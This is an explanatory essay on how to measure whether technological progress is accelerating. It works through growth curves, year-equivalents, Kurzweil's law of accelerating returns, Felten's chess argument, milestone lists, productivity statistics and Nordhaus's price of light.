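# Is technological progress accelerating? Measuring its speed in the past and in the future

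## What does "ten years of progress in one year" mean?

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make or do with a given amount of work and materials, such as engines that get more power from a tonne of coal, fields that yield more grain, or computers that do more calculations per second. People have long discussed whether this improvement is speeding up. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated", and in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Economists, historians and AI researchers have since tried to measure the acceleration. They often state their results in years, such as a decade of progress in one year or a century of progress in a decade.

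A year is a unit of time, so using it to measure progress requires choosing what to measure, how to count the gains, and which past period to compare them with. Each choice can change the answer severalfold, so two people can look at the same history and disagree about whether technology is accelerating.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose a battery stores 100 units of energy per kilogram this year, 110 next year and 125 the year after. Those numbers are the level of the technology. The rate is how much the level changes in a year, which is 10 units and then 15. Acceleration is the change in the rate, here 5 units. A rival battery that gained 50 units every year would be improving much faster, but it would not be accelerating.

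A rate can be a number of units or a percentage, and the two can move in opposite directions, so whether progress is accelerating can depend on which one you use. If the battery had gone from 100 to 110 to 120.5, its yearly gain would have risen from 10 units to 10.5, while its percentage growth would have fallen from 10% to about 9.5%.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The tables below show three shapes of growth that come up often in this subject. Each starts at 100 and reaches 200 after ten years, so they would be easy to confuse during the first decade.

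Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Because the level keeps rising, that fixed amount is a shrinking percentage of it.

| Year | Level | Gain over ten years | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| 30 | 400 | 100 | 33% |

Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor in every period. The percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant, while the absolute gain gets larger each period.

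| Year | Level | Gain over ten years | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 100% |
| 30 | 800 | 400 | 100% |

Exponential growth can be slow or fast, although in everyday speech "exponential" means something like "alarmingly fast". The computer scientist Edward Felten noted in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially but doesn't produce an explosion of wealth.

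Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth in that its percentage rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In this example, the percentage rate doubles when the level doubles.

| Year | Level | Years taken to double | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 5% a year |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 10% a year |
| 15 | 400 | 5 | 20% a year |
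| 17.5 | 800 | 2.5 | 40% a year |
| 18.75 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 80% a year |

The table uses the formula 2,000 ÷ (20 − year), which goes to infinity at year 20. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola that fits the past well has to stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity.

Writers on AI often call growth of this kind "superexponential". *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines this as growth with a positive third derivative, which means that the acceleration is itself increasing. Ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition. In the exponential table, the ten-year gain rises by 100 and then, a decade later, by 200, so the acceleration increases even though the percentage growth rate stays constant. A better test, also in the paper, is whether the doubling time shrinks. The doubling time is roughly 0.69 divided by the growth rate (as a fraction per year),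 so it shrinks only if the percentage rate rises, and Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee this.

### Counting progress in years

A year-equivalent is an amount of progress stated as the number of years it would have taken at some reference rate, that is, at the pace of a past period chosen for comparison. One divides the progress by the reference rate. There are two conventions for doing so, one for each kind of rate:

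- *Absolute gains:* (new level − old level) ÷ (units gained per year in the reference period).
- *Percentage gains:* log(new level ÷ old level) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate in the reference period). The logarithm makes every doubling count for the same amount, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

A technology that starts at a level of 1 and improves by 2% a year reaches 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.24, after a century, a gain of 6.24. It gained 0.02 in the first year, so at that pace the century's gain would have taken 6.24 ÷ 0.02, or about 312 years. Measured in percentages, the century counts as exactly 100 years of progress, because the technology improved by the same 2% every year.

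The two answers also differ on whether progress accelerated. By absolute gains, only about 85 of the 312 year-equivalents fall in the first fifty years and the rest fall in the second fifty, so progress sped up a great deal. The hundredth year adds 0.142, about seven times as much as the first year. By percentage gains, each half-century contains 50 year-equivalents, so progress did not speed up. The choice of reference year matters just as much under the absolute convention. Measured at the pace of the last year instead of the first, the century contains only 44 years of progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated that the twenty-first century would contain 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its opening years.

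Progress can reasonably be measured in either absolute or percentage terms. Absolute gains seem natural where each unit is worth about as much as the last, as with years added to life expectancy, but they work badly for anything that grows very fast. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that automated research could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He put that decade's progress at five orders of magnitude or more, a 100,000-fold improvement, or a bit over threefold a year. At that steady pace, the next ordinary year would add more than twice as many units as the entire decade before it. Measured in absolute terms, "a decade of progress in a year" would therefore happen every year without any speed-up. The forecast is only meaningful in percentage terms, where it means another 100,000-fold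 improvement within twelve months.

Productivity statistics show the same split. Economists commonly use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, as a proxy for the level of technology. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that American TFP since the Second World War has risen each year by about 2.45% *of its 1947 level*, so its growth has been linear rather than exponential. After 40 years of such growth, TFP has roughly doubled but the yearly increase is the same size, so the percentage growth rate has halved. After 60 years, the rate is about 1%.

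Philippon imagines two forecasters, George and Daniela, who in 1983 use data since 1947 to predict TFP up to 2019. George fits an exponential curve and Daniela fits a straight line. Both match the past about equally well. George then spends decades puzzling over a slowdown that Daniela doesn't see. A year in the late 2000s is equivalent to one year of progress at the 1947 rate if we measure absolute gains, but only about 0.4 of a year if we measure percentage gains.

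The two curves make different predictions, which can be tested. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared them on American data from 1890 to 2022, and the additive model did decisively better. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger. The additive trend can still change slope, as it did when the American increments became larger around 1930. The paper estimates that with growth of 2% a year and measurement noise of 1%, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ clearly. At that sort of growth rate, three or four years of data are too few to identify the shape of a trend reliably.

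### Computer chess and the choice of scale

Felten's main example, computer chess, shows a problem that arises even before progress is divided by a reference rate. Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points, with a draw counting as half. According to Princeton CITP, computing power grew by about 60% a year for more than thirty years, and chess algorithms improved at a similarly exponential pace, but the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line.

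Computer chess ratings rose by about 50 Elo points a year, so ten years of progress meant a gain of 500 points or, measured by the computing power used, an increase by a factor of about 110. Felten concluded that if designing better machines is like playing better chess, exponential improvement in the designer gives only linear improvement in the designs, and machines that design their successors need not set off an "intelligence explosion".

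Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten conceded the mathematics in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Exponentiating every Elo rating gives a new scale, which he called ExpElo, where the *ratio* of two ratings predicts the result instead of the difference. Both scales give identical predictions for every game. If ExpElo is set up so that the ratio of two ratings is the ratio in which the players can expect to share the points, 50 Elo points a year becomes growth of about 33% a year, with a doubling every 2.4 years. Exponentiating any linearly growing measure makes its growth exponential, and taking the logarithm of any exponentially growing measure makes its growth linear.

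Felten still preferred Elo because Arpad Elo devised it long before this argument began and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly along it, 200 points apart. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only order players from worse to better, so any number attached to that ordering is arbitrary. This is slightly overstated, because ratings also predict how often one player will beat another. But both scales give the same predictions, so the predictions cannot be used to decide whether to count differences or ratios. Custom is a reasonable way to choose between the scales when describing chess players, but it is weak support for a conclusion about intelligence explosions, since the same history measured in ExpElo shows exponential inputs and exponential outputs.

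Chess skill has a ceiling on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. To estimate it, Felten considers a program that makes one wrong move in a hundred, in games where each side makes fifty moves. The program plays about half its games without a mistake and at least draws those, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which means it is no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Using research by Ken Regan, he placed the ceiling near 3600, when the best programs were at 3400 to 3500, and expected progress to flatten within a few years. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) puts the ceiling nearer 4000, because at about that strength a player could steer every game to a draw. The exact figure is uncertain, but near any such ceiling measured progress slows to nothing however fast computers improve, and the same is true of every test with a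 maximum score.

### A jump, a steady speed-up and continuing acceleration

Even if we agree on what to measure and on what scale, "ten years of progress in one year" could describe several quite different futures. The table shows how many years' worth of progress happen in each of four years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
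| Constant speed-up factor of ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Continuing acceleration | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 |

At the end of the first year nobody could tell them apart. By the end of the fourth they differ more than tenfold.

AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measures their size in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200 new units are 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years passed, the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years. The result depends on whether the researcher judges the earlier trend to be linear or exponential. If the measure had been growing exponentially from 600 units, at a third of a percent a year, the same jump would be about 81 years.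 The difference is much greater for larger jumps. A rise from 600 to 6,000 is 2,700 years of progress on the linear trend and about 690 on the exponential one.

A single jump is not evidence that later progress will be faster. After one discontinuity, AI Impacts therefore keeps the old trend as its best guess for future progress. It treats the measure as having entered a faster phase only after two discontinuities in a row.

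If the speed-up factor is constant, the rate of progress steps up once and then stays there, so progress accelerates only at the step. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of progress in a decade. That is an average of ten times the past century's rate, which leaves open how the progress would be spread over the decade. For progress to keep accelerating, the factor has to keep rising, as it did in a model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) that they have since replaced. They guessed that AI able to match the best human programmers would make progress in AI software 5 times faster, and that the multiplier would then rise to 25, 250 and 2,000 as AI systems passed further milestones.

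### Which quantity, which scale, which reference period?

Readers can ask three questions about a claim of years of progress. The first is what exactly is supposed to have improved, because "technology" is too vague to have a measurable rate. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Is technological change accelerating?*, the opening post noted that Moore's law only tracks how many transistors fit cheaply on a chip. A commenter added that clock speed, another measure of the same chips, had stopped growing exponentially. Whether computing was still advancing rapidly depended on which measure one used.

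A claim about the speed of progress should specify what quantity it measures, whether it counts units, percentages or points on a constructed scale, and which past period supplies the reference rate. A forecasting question from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, specifies all three. The quantity is "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress is therefore measured in multiples rather than units. The reference period runs from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, and the question is whether effective compute will grow by at least the same multiple in any two-year period before 2029, even if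 the faster growth doesn't last. Matching six years of growth in two would be a speed-up by a factor of three.

But the same page also describes the threefold speed-up as fitting the three years of progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into every year. That is a different threshold unless AI improved equally fast in both periods. METR saw signs that some forecasters had interpreted the concepts differently.

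Sometimes the reference rate is hypothetical rather than historical. The multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland use compares a company's progress in algorithms with what it would achieve at the same time without AI help, so a multiplier of 5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. If new ideas have become harder to find and unaided researchers now make progress at half their old pace, a multiplier of 5 makes progress only two and a half times as fast as before. A chart of progress over time would show this smaller speed-up.

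## Will the twenty-first century hold 20,000 years of progress, as Ray Kurzweil calculated?

Kurzweil reached 20,000 years by assuming that the rate of technological progress doubles every ten years. If it does, his figure is roughly right. But the evidence for the doubling is weak outside computing, and even in computing it is weaker than he expected.

### From Henry Adams to Kurzweil

The idea is much older than Kurzweil. In *A Law of Acceleration*, written in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power people got from coal, which he estimated had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He counted useful power rather than tonnes because a tonne yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so the tonnage had to grow only 16- to 21-fold. He also took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean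 steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered accurate enough.

Adams had no figures for the years before about 1820, so he guessed. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and extended it back to 1400, remarking that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He expected Americans in 2000 to control unlimited power, although he acknowledged that human thought might, like a vegetable, reach its limits of growth.

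In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extended the idea to all technology and to the biological evolution that preceded it. His central premise is that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the "paradigm shift rate", doubles about every decade. A paradigm here is a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers more powerful.

Kurzweil's explanation for the doubling is feedback. Evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to make the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. He gives a small model of how this works:

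- Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers.
- That knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available.

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers is also growing exponentially, which makes the percentage growth rate rise. He assumes that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced, however much people already know. If new knowledge gets harder to produce as it accumulates, the basic loop produces slower than exponential growth.

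Kurzweil's other premise is that when one method reaches its limits, a new one takes over and keeps the overall trend going. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, which makes an S-shaped curve. In computing he counts five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

But a new method doesn't always appear. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter (not the essay of the same name by Anthropic's Dario Amodei), gives the example of the human speed record. Trains overtook horses, and then cars, aeroplanes and rockets each raised the record, so the trend looked exponential well into the twentieth century. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, and that record stood for more than half a century.

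### The arithmetic

Suppose that in 2000 the world makes one year of progress per year, and that this rate doubles every decade. By 2010 it is 2, by 2020 it is 4, and by 2100 it is 1,024. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end, the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates total progress, because the rate reaches that value only at the end of the decade, while counting each decade at its opening rate understates it. A continuous calculation, in which the rate rises smoothly, gives a total in between.

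| Rate used for each decade | Progress in 2000–2100 | Calendar time to make the first 100 years of progress | Progress in 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| Smoothly rising rate | about 14,800 years | 30 years | 14 years |
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | 34 years | 10 years |

Kurzweil seems to have applied each decade's closing rate of progress to the whole decade. He wrote that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years, and this method gives exactly that figure. The first decade produces 20 years of progress, the second produces 40, and the next five years produce the remaining 40 at eight times the original rate.

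Kurzweil also wrote that the twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is more than any row of the table gives. With a constant doubling time, that figure would require the rate to double about every 18 years, or slightly less. The mismatch may be deliberate, because he believes the doubling time has been getting shorter.

Kurzweil's total depends heavily on the doubling time, which mattered less to Adams's argument. If the rate of progress rises smoothly and doubles every 15 years, the century would hold about 2,200 years of progress instead of 14,800, and if it doubles every 20 years, about 900. The total also depends on counting absolute gains, since in percentage terms a century of steady doubling is 100 years of progress.

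### Felten's objection

In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, Felten, who made the argument about computer chess, worked backwards from Kurzweil's 20,000 years. To reach that figure, the rate of progress would have to rise 7% a year, doubling every ten years. The decade from 1992 to 2002 would then have brought as much progress as the whole period from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. Felten thought this couldn't be right on any reasonable definition of progress.

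If progress doubles every decade and the latest decade's progress is 1, the decade before it brought a half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. However far back the series goes, the earlier decades never add up to more than 1.

Kurzweil's calculation can be partly defended, because a slower doubling in the past gives the past more weight. If the twentieth century held 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, the 1990s contributed only about 7 of them. But the forecast is then harder to defend. In *The Singularity*, a talk from around the same time as the essay, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. Those years have now passed, and they brought smartphones, cheap genome sequencing and AI that writes software, while the twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer itself. It is hard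 to name a broad measure on which the recent gains are four times as large.

The 20,000 years in Kurzweil's essay are years of progress at today's rate, which are easy to confuse with calendar years. Stewart Brand, in *Escape velocity*, summarised another Kurzweil talk as predicting that the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000, but those are calendar years, and progress in most of them was far slower than today. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all the progress in history would equal about 14 years at today's rate, and we would match it in the next ten years rather than 90.

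Any running total that doubles at least once a decade passes Felten's test, and many in computing have grown much faster. In biology, scientists had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2022, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of Kurzweil's 2024 book. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 then predicted the shapes of over 200 million, more than a thousand times the earlier total.

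That was a major advance, but medicine did not become a thousand times better in 2022. Counts like this can grow much faster than the benefits to people. Felten was thinking of human knowledge, understanding and well-being, and people in 1992 already had vaccines, anaesthetics, electric light and jet travel. If progress means those things, the following decade can't have doubled everything achieved before it.

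### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence about technology as a whole is a chart of important events. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet, with the gaps between events shrinking all the way.

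One version uses 27 milestones listed by the forecaster Theodore Modis. They include agriculture (11,000 years ago), the wheel and writing (4,900), Greek democracy (2,400), the number zero (1,440), printing (539), the steam engine (225), the car and radio (100), and the transistor (50). Each of these is very roughly half as far back as the one before.

A list can have this pattern even if events didn't speed up. Suppose equally important inventions arrived at a steady rate for 10,000 years, and a historian's chance of including one is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 200 to 400 years ago contains twice as many inventions as the period from 100 to 200 years ago, but each is about half as likely to make the list. Both periods therefore supply the same number of milestones. The gaps between milestones double each time their age doubles, which would produce a straight line on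 Kurzweil's chart.

*Machines of Loving Grace* argues that something like this happened. People can usually name many individuals from the last two centuries, a few from the seventeenth, and hardly any from the twelfth, although plenty happened then. Memory fades in the same way for inventions, which affects lists of them. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, germ theory, the periodic table and the railway, and most of its biological events lead towards humans.

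The chart's shape also depends on how events are grouped. Modis puts the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles into a single milestone 430 million years ago. Splitting it into six would produce a burst of rapid change in the distant past. The gap after an event also can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so an event from 100 years ago can't have a gap of 1,000 years after it. When the ages on a chart run from ten billion years down to five years, this limit alone pushes the points towards a downward line.

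Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen different sources. That is good evidence that he did not invent the pattern by choosing events to suit himself. But people living at about the same time wrote all the sources and knew recent history best, so the sources share a bias, and their agreement is much weaker evidence against that.

The most careful defence of the pattern comes from Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He compared Modis's list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The two men worked separately and had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were works by Russian scientists. Their lists differ a good deal, especially for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate (a gap of 100 years is 0.01 milestones per year) and looked for the curve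 that fitted best:

- *Modis's list:* milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)
- *Panov's list:* milestones per year = about 1.9 ÷ (2027 − year)

Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev at first had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events, but the close match persuaded him that the regularity was real. The same form of equation also described world population until the early 1970s.

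These curves are hyperbolic, whereas Kurzweil calls the trend exponential, and this makes a large difference to the forecast. On the Modis curve, the rate of progress took about 65 years to double from its 1900 level and 14.5 years from its 2000 level. The 1990s contain only about a twentieth as much progress as the 10,000 years before them, so Felten's objection does not refute a count of milestones, but this is because the count lacks the ten-year doubling that Kurzweil's calculation needs. The curve also does not lead to 20,000 years of progress by 2100, because it reaches infinity in 2029.

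Korotayev does not expect this. He interprets the formula's end date as a sign of a turning point, after which change slows over the long term, and he thinks the slowdown began a few decades before that date. His main analogy is population, whose growth stopped being hyperbolic in the early 1970s and has since slowed. The analogy is only suggestive, since population growth slowed because people had fewer children, which doesn't require technology to slow.

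A simpler explanation is that the end dates reflect when the lists were written. If lists include fewer old events because people remember recent ones better, the fitted curve will rise steeply near the date of the list. Modis and Panov both wrote in the early 2000s. Panov's method put the end point in 2004, and an earlier calculation by Sergey Grinchenko put it in 1981. In 1904, Adams thought that one more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind". Two independent lists from 1900 with end points near 2029 would be much better evidence for a real law than two from around 2000.

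Events since then do not settle the matter, because someone still has to decide which ones count as milestones. The Modis curve implies that by 2026 there should be about two milestones every three years, each comparable to the steam engine or the transistor. Smartphones, gene editing and large language models could account for several of these.

### How the law has fared in computing

Kurzweil's case is strongest in computing, which offers measurements instead of lists. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed even this part in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Gordon Moore's original observation concerned the number of components on a chip at the lowest manufacturing cost. Tuomi argued that others had stretched it to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and finally social development, often far beyond the evidence. In a passage included in the mailing-list post *An Abstract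 from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, he complained that people had defined technical advances as development and had smoothed kinks out of the history. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, also drew attention to Tuomi's point that the law has several versions with different claims.

Kurzweil argued that Moore's law is only one stage of a longer trend. He preferred to measure calculations per second per dollar, which also captures improvements in computer design. Using 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he found that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This measure doesn't depend on transistors, so it addresses part of Tuomi's criticism, but not the complaint about treating faster computers as progress in general.

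The 2001 essay also gives a formula for the trend, so we can compare it with what happened next. The formula implies that computing power per dollar would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), put the actual rise since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, with a doubling about every sixteen months. The two figures may not use identical data, but a twentyfold shortfall is large. Computing kept improving extremely fast, without the carbon nanotube circuits that Kurzweil had expected to replace flat silicon chips. But its percentage growth rate did not keep rising. The doubling time rose from about twelve months to sixteen, while the formula implied it would fall to eleven.

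Even for computing power, "four times the progress of the twentieth century" has no clear meaning. By Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar doubled about 48 times in the twentieth century. If it doubles every sixteen months, it doubles about 19 times in 25 years. That is 0.4 times the century's progress if we count doublings, but about 440,000 times if we measure the absolute increase in computing power per dollar.

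In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology, but in the 2024 book he states it mainly for information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance helps people design the next. He still expects the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times, around 2045. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. He also writes that in the early 2020s we entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential curve has no such part, because the place where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the axes.

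Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. In the talk from about 2001, he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In 2024 he predicted that diligent people would reach that point by about 2029. His forecast for AI has held up far better. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a strict Turing test, meaning that judges questioning a computer and a person by text couldn't tell which was which. Many observers at the time thought this would never happen. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was still in the 2040s or 2050s when he began drafting the 2024 book, but by May 2022 it had moved to 2029. Kurzweil's AI forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper for thirty years, but didn't require the rate of all technological progress to double every decade.

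## How can the rate of technological progress be measured?

Researchers have to measure technological progress indirectly, through things that change when technology improves: how much an economy produces from its workers and machines, what a service costs, how well devices perform, what inventors patent, and how soon people use new inventions. These measures often give conflicting results, and some would show no acceleration even if progress were accelerating.

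### Total factor productivity

Economists calculate TFP by subtraction. They commonly assume that a country's output (Y) depends on its capital, meaning machines and buildings (K), on its labour (L), and on a number that stands for everything else (A):

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A is TFP. The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Adding 1% more capital then raises output by about α%, and adding 1% more labour raises it by about (1 − α)%. For small changes these effects add up, so

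TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth.

Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%. Capital contributes a third of 4%, or 1.33 percentage points of the growth, and labour contributes two thirds of 1%, or 0.67 points. Together they contribute 2 points, and the remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

Because TFP is whatever is left over, it includes everything else that affects output, along with any errors in the other three figures. One such influence is utilisation, which is how hard a business works its existing machines and people. If orders collapse and a factory runs at half speed while keeping all its machines and paying its staff for the same hours, its measured TFP halves, then doubles when orders return, even though its technology hasn't changed. Economists can partly correct for this, and the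 swings largely cancel out over decades, but over two or three years they can easily be bigger than the effect of new technology.

TFP also changes for reasons that have little to do with technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) attribute differences in TFP between countries partly to the range of technologies people use and partly to non-technological factors that affect how efficiently they use them. For example, TFP can rise without new technology if a government removes a tariff or workers move from struggling farms to busy factories.

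The errors can be large. Comin and Hobijn cite two estimates of TFP growth during Singapore's economic boom. Alwyn Young put it at −0.7% a year and Chang-Tai Hsieh at 2.2%. Over thirty years, the first rate would reduce TFP by about a fifth and the second would nearly double it.

TFP is hard to measure partly because statisticians have to decide what counts as more capital. If they treat one computer with double the speed as two computers, some of the benefit of better computers is counted as capital growth instead of TFP growth. Output is also hard to measure, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index overstates inflation by one point a year, it understates output growth by one point, and in the example above true TFP growth would be 2% instead of 1%.

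### The price of light

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, tested price indices on lighting, a service people have always wanted. Light is the same service whether it comes from a fire, a candle or a bulb, so he could price it in lumen-hours. A candle gives about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb gives nearly a hundred times as much.

He made some of the measurements himself, as Tim Harford describes in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He burned 9 kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a light meter. Then he filled a Roman lamp with an eggcup of sesame oil, which burned all day with a brighter and steadier light.

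A sesame-oil lamp produces about 0.06 lumens per watt, according to Nordhaus's figures in HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*. A whale-oil lamp produces 0.13 and an early gas lamp 0.25. Electric bulbs produced 2.6 in 1883 and 14 in 1990, and the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. The table, based on the BBC article, combines these gains with rising wages to show how long one modern bulb would have to shine to give the light that people could get for 60 hours of work.

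| Source of light | Light from 60 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, eighteenth century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 52 years |

The working time needed to buy a given amount of light fell about 500,000-fold from the wood fire to the last bulb in the comparison, but at a very uneven pace. The amount of light an hour of work could buy rose about fifteenfold between 1900 and 1920, about 24-fold over the next seventy years, and then fivefold in two years when people could switch to a different kind of bulb.

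Nordhaus then compared the true price of light with the price a conventional index would have shown. Such an index tracks the prices of what people buy to make light, such as candles, oil and electricity. By that measure, the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 (*The Trouble with GDP*, 2017). But the price of a lumen-hour fell to about one three-hundredth of its 1800 level (Bresnahan and Gordon, *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, 1996). Nordhaus concluded that the conventional method overstates the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The error is only about 3.6% in a typical year, but it compounds over almost two centuries.

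A separate study, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), found that the inflation-adjusted price of lighting in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, and that people used 40,000 times as much of it by the end of that period.

How far this applies to the rest of the economy is much less certain. Nordhaus sorted goods and services into three groups, from those that had hardly changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care. He guessed a yearly error for each group and recalculated the growth in real wages from 1800 to 1992. Bresnahan and Gordon give the results, along with a check by the economist Charles Hulten, who took the average American's disposable income in 1991, about $17,200, and worked out what each estimate implied for 1800.

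| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 | Growth per year | Implied income in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | 13-fold | 1.3% | $1,300 |
| Nordhaus, low error | 40-fold | 1.9% | $430 |
| Nordhaus, high error | 190-fold | 2.8% | $90 |

An income of $90 a year is about 25 cents a day, which is hard to believe. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that people benefit less from each extra lumen, so a thousand times as much light isn't worth a thousand times as much. The price of a lumen-hour is therefore a good measure of progress in lighting but a poor measure of how much better off people are.

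These errors matter less for measuring acceleration. If official figures had understated growth by one percentage point every year since 1800, they would still show correctly how much the growth rate had changed. Estimates of acceleration would be wrong only if the error had grown or shrunk.

### Goods that did not exist before

Lumens measure the light output of every kind of lamp, but there is no similar unit for comparing penicillin with what people used before it, and in 1900 nobody could buy an antibiotic at any price.

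Statistical agencies have usually been late to add new products to price indexes. Bresnahan and Gordon note that the US consumer price index left out cars until 1935, and video recorders until 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume. Prices tend to fall fastest in those early years. Adjusted for quality and inflation, car prices fell about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940, and faster in the first decade.

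Even when the agency adds a new item, it treats the entire price difference between the new item and the old one as a difference in quality. Suppose a $120 product replaces a $100 one, and buyers would have paid $300 for it. They have gained a great deal, but the index shows no change in the cost of living.

In principle, economists can include new goods by estimating a "virtual price", the price at which nobody would buy the product. They treat this as its price before it existed, so its arrival counts as a price cut. Jerry Hausman did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios and found a virtual price about twice the shop price. He calculated that if other new cereals were similar, the official price index for cereal could be as much as 25% too high.

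This method assumes that purchases reflect how much people benefit, but they don't always. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of hemlines. When fashion moves from high hemlines to low ones, buyers behave as if the low ones were a valuable new good. When they switch back a few years later, the method would count a second gain, although nobody is better off than at the start. The car raises a different problem. It is indispensable in a modern suburb, but people in 1895 often lived within walking distance of work and shops, so today's demand for cars exaggerates what their invention was worth.

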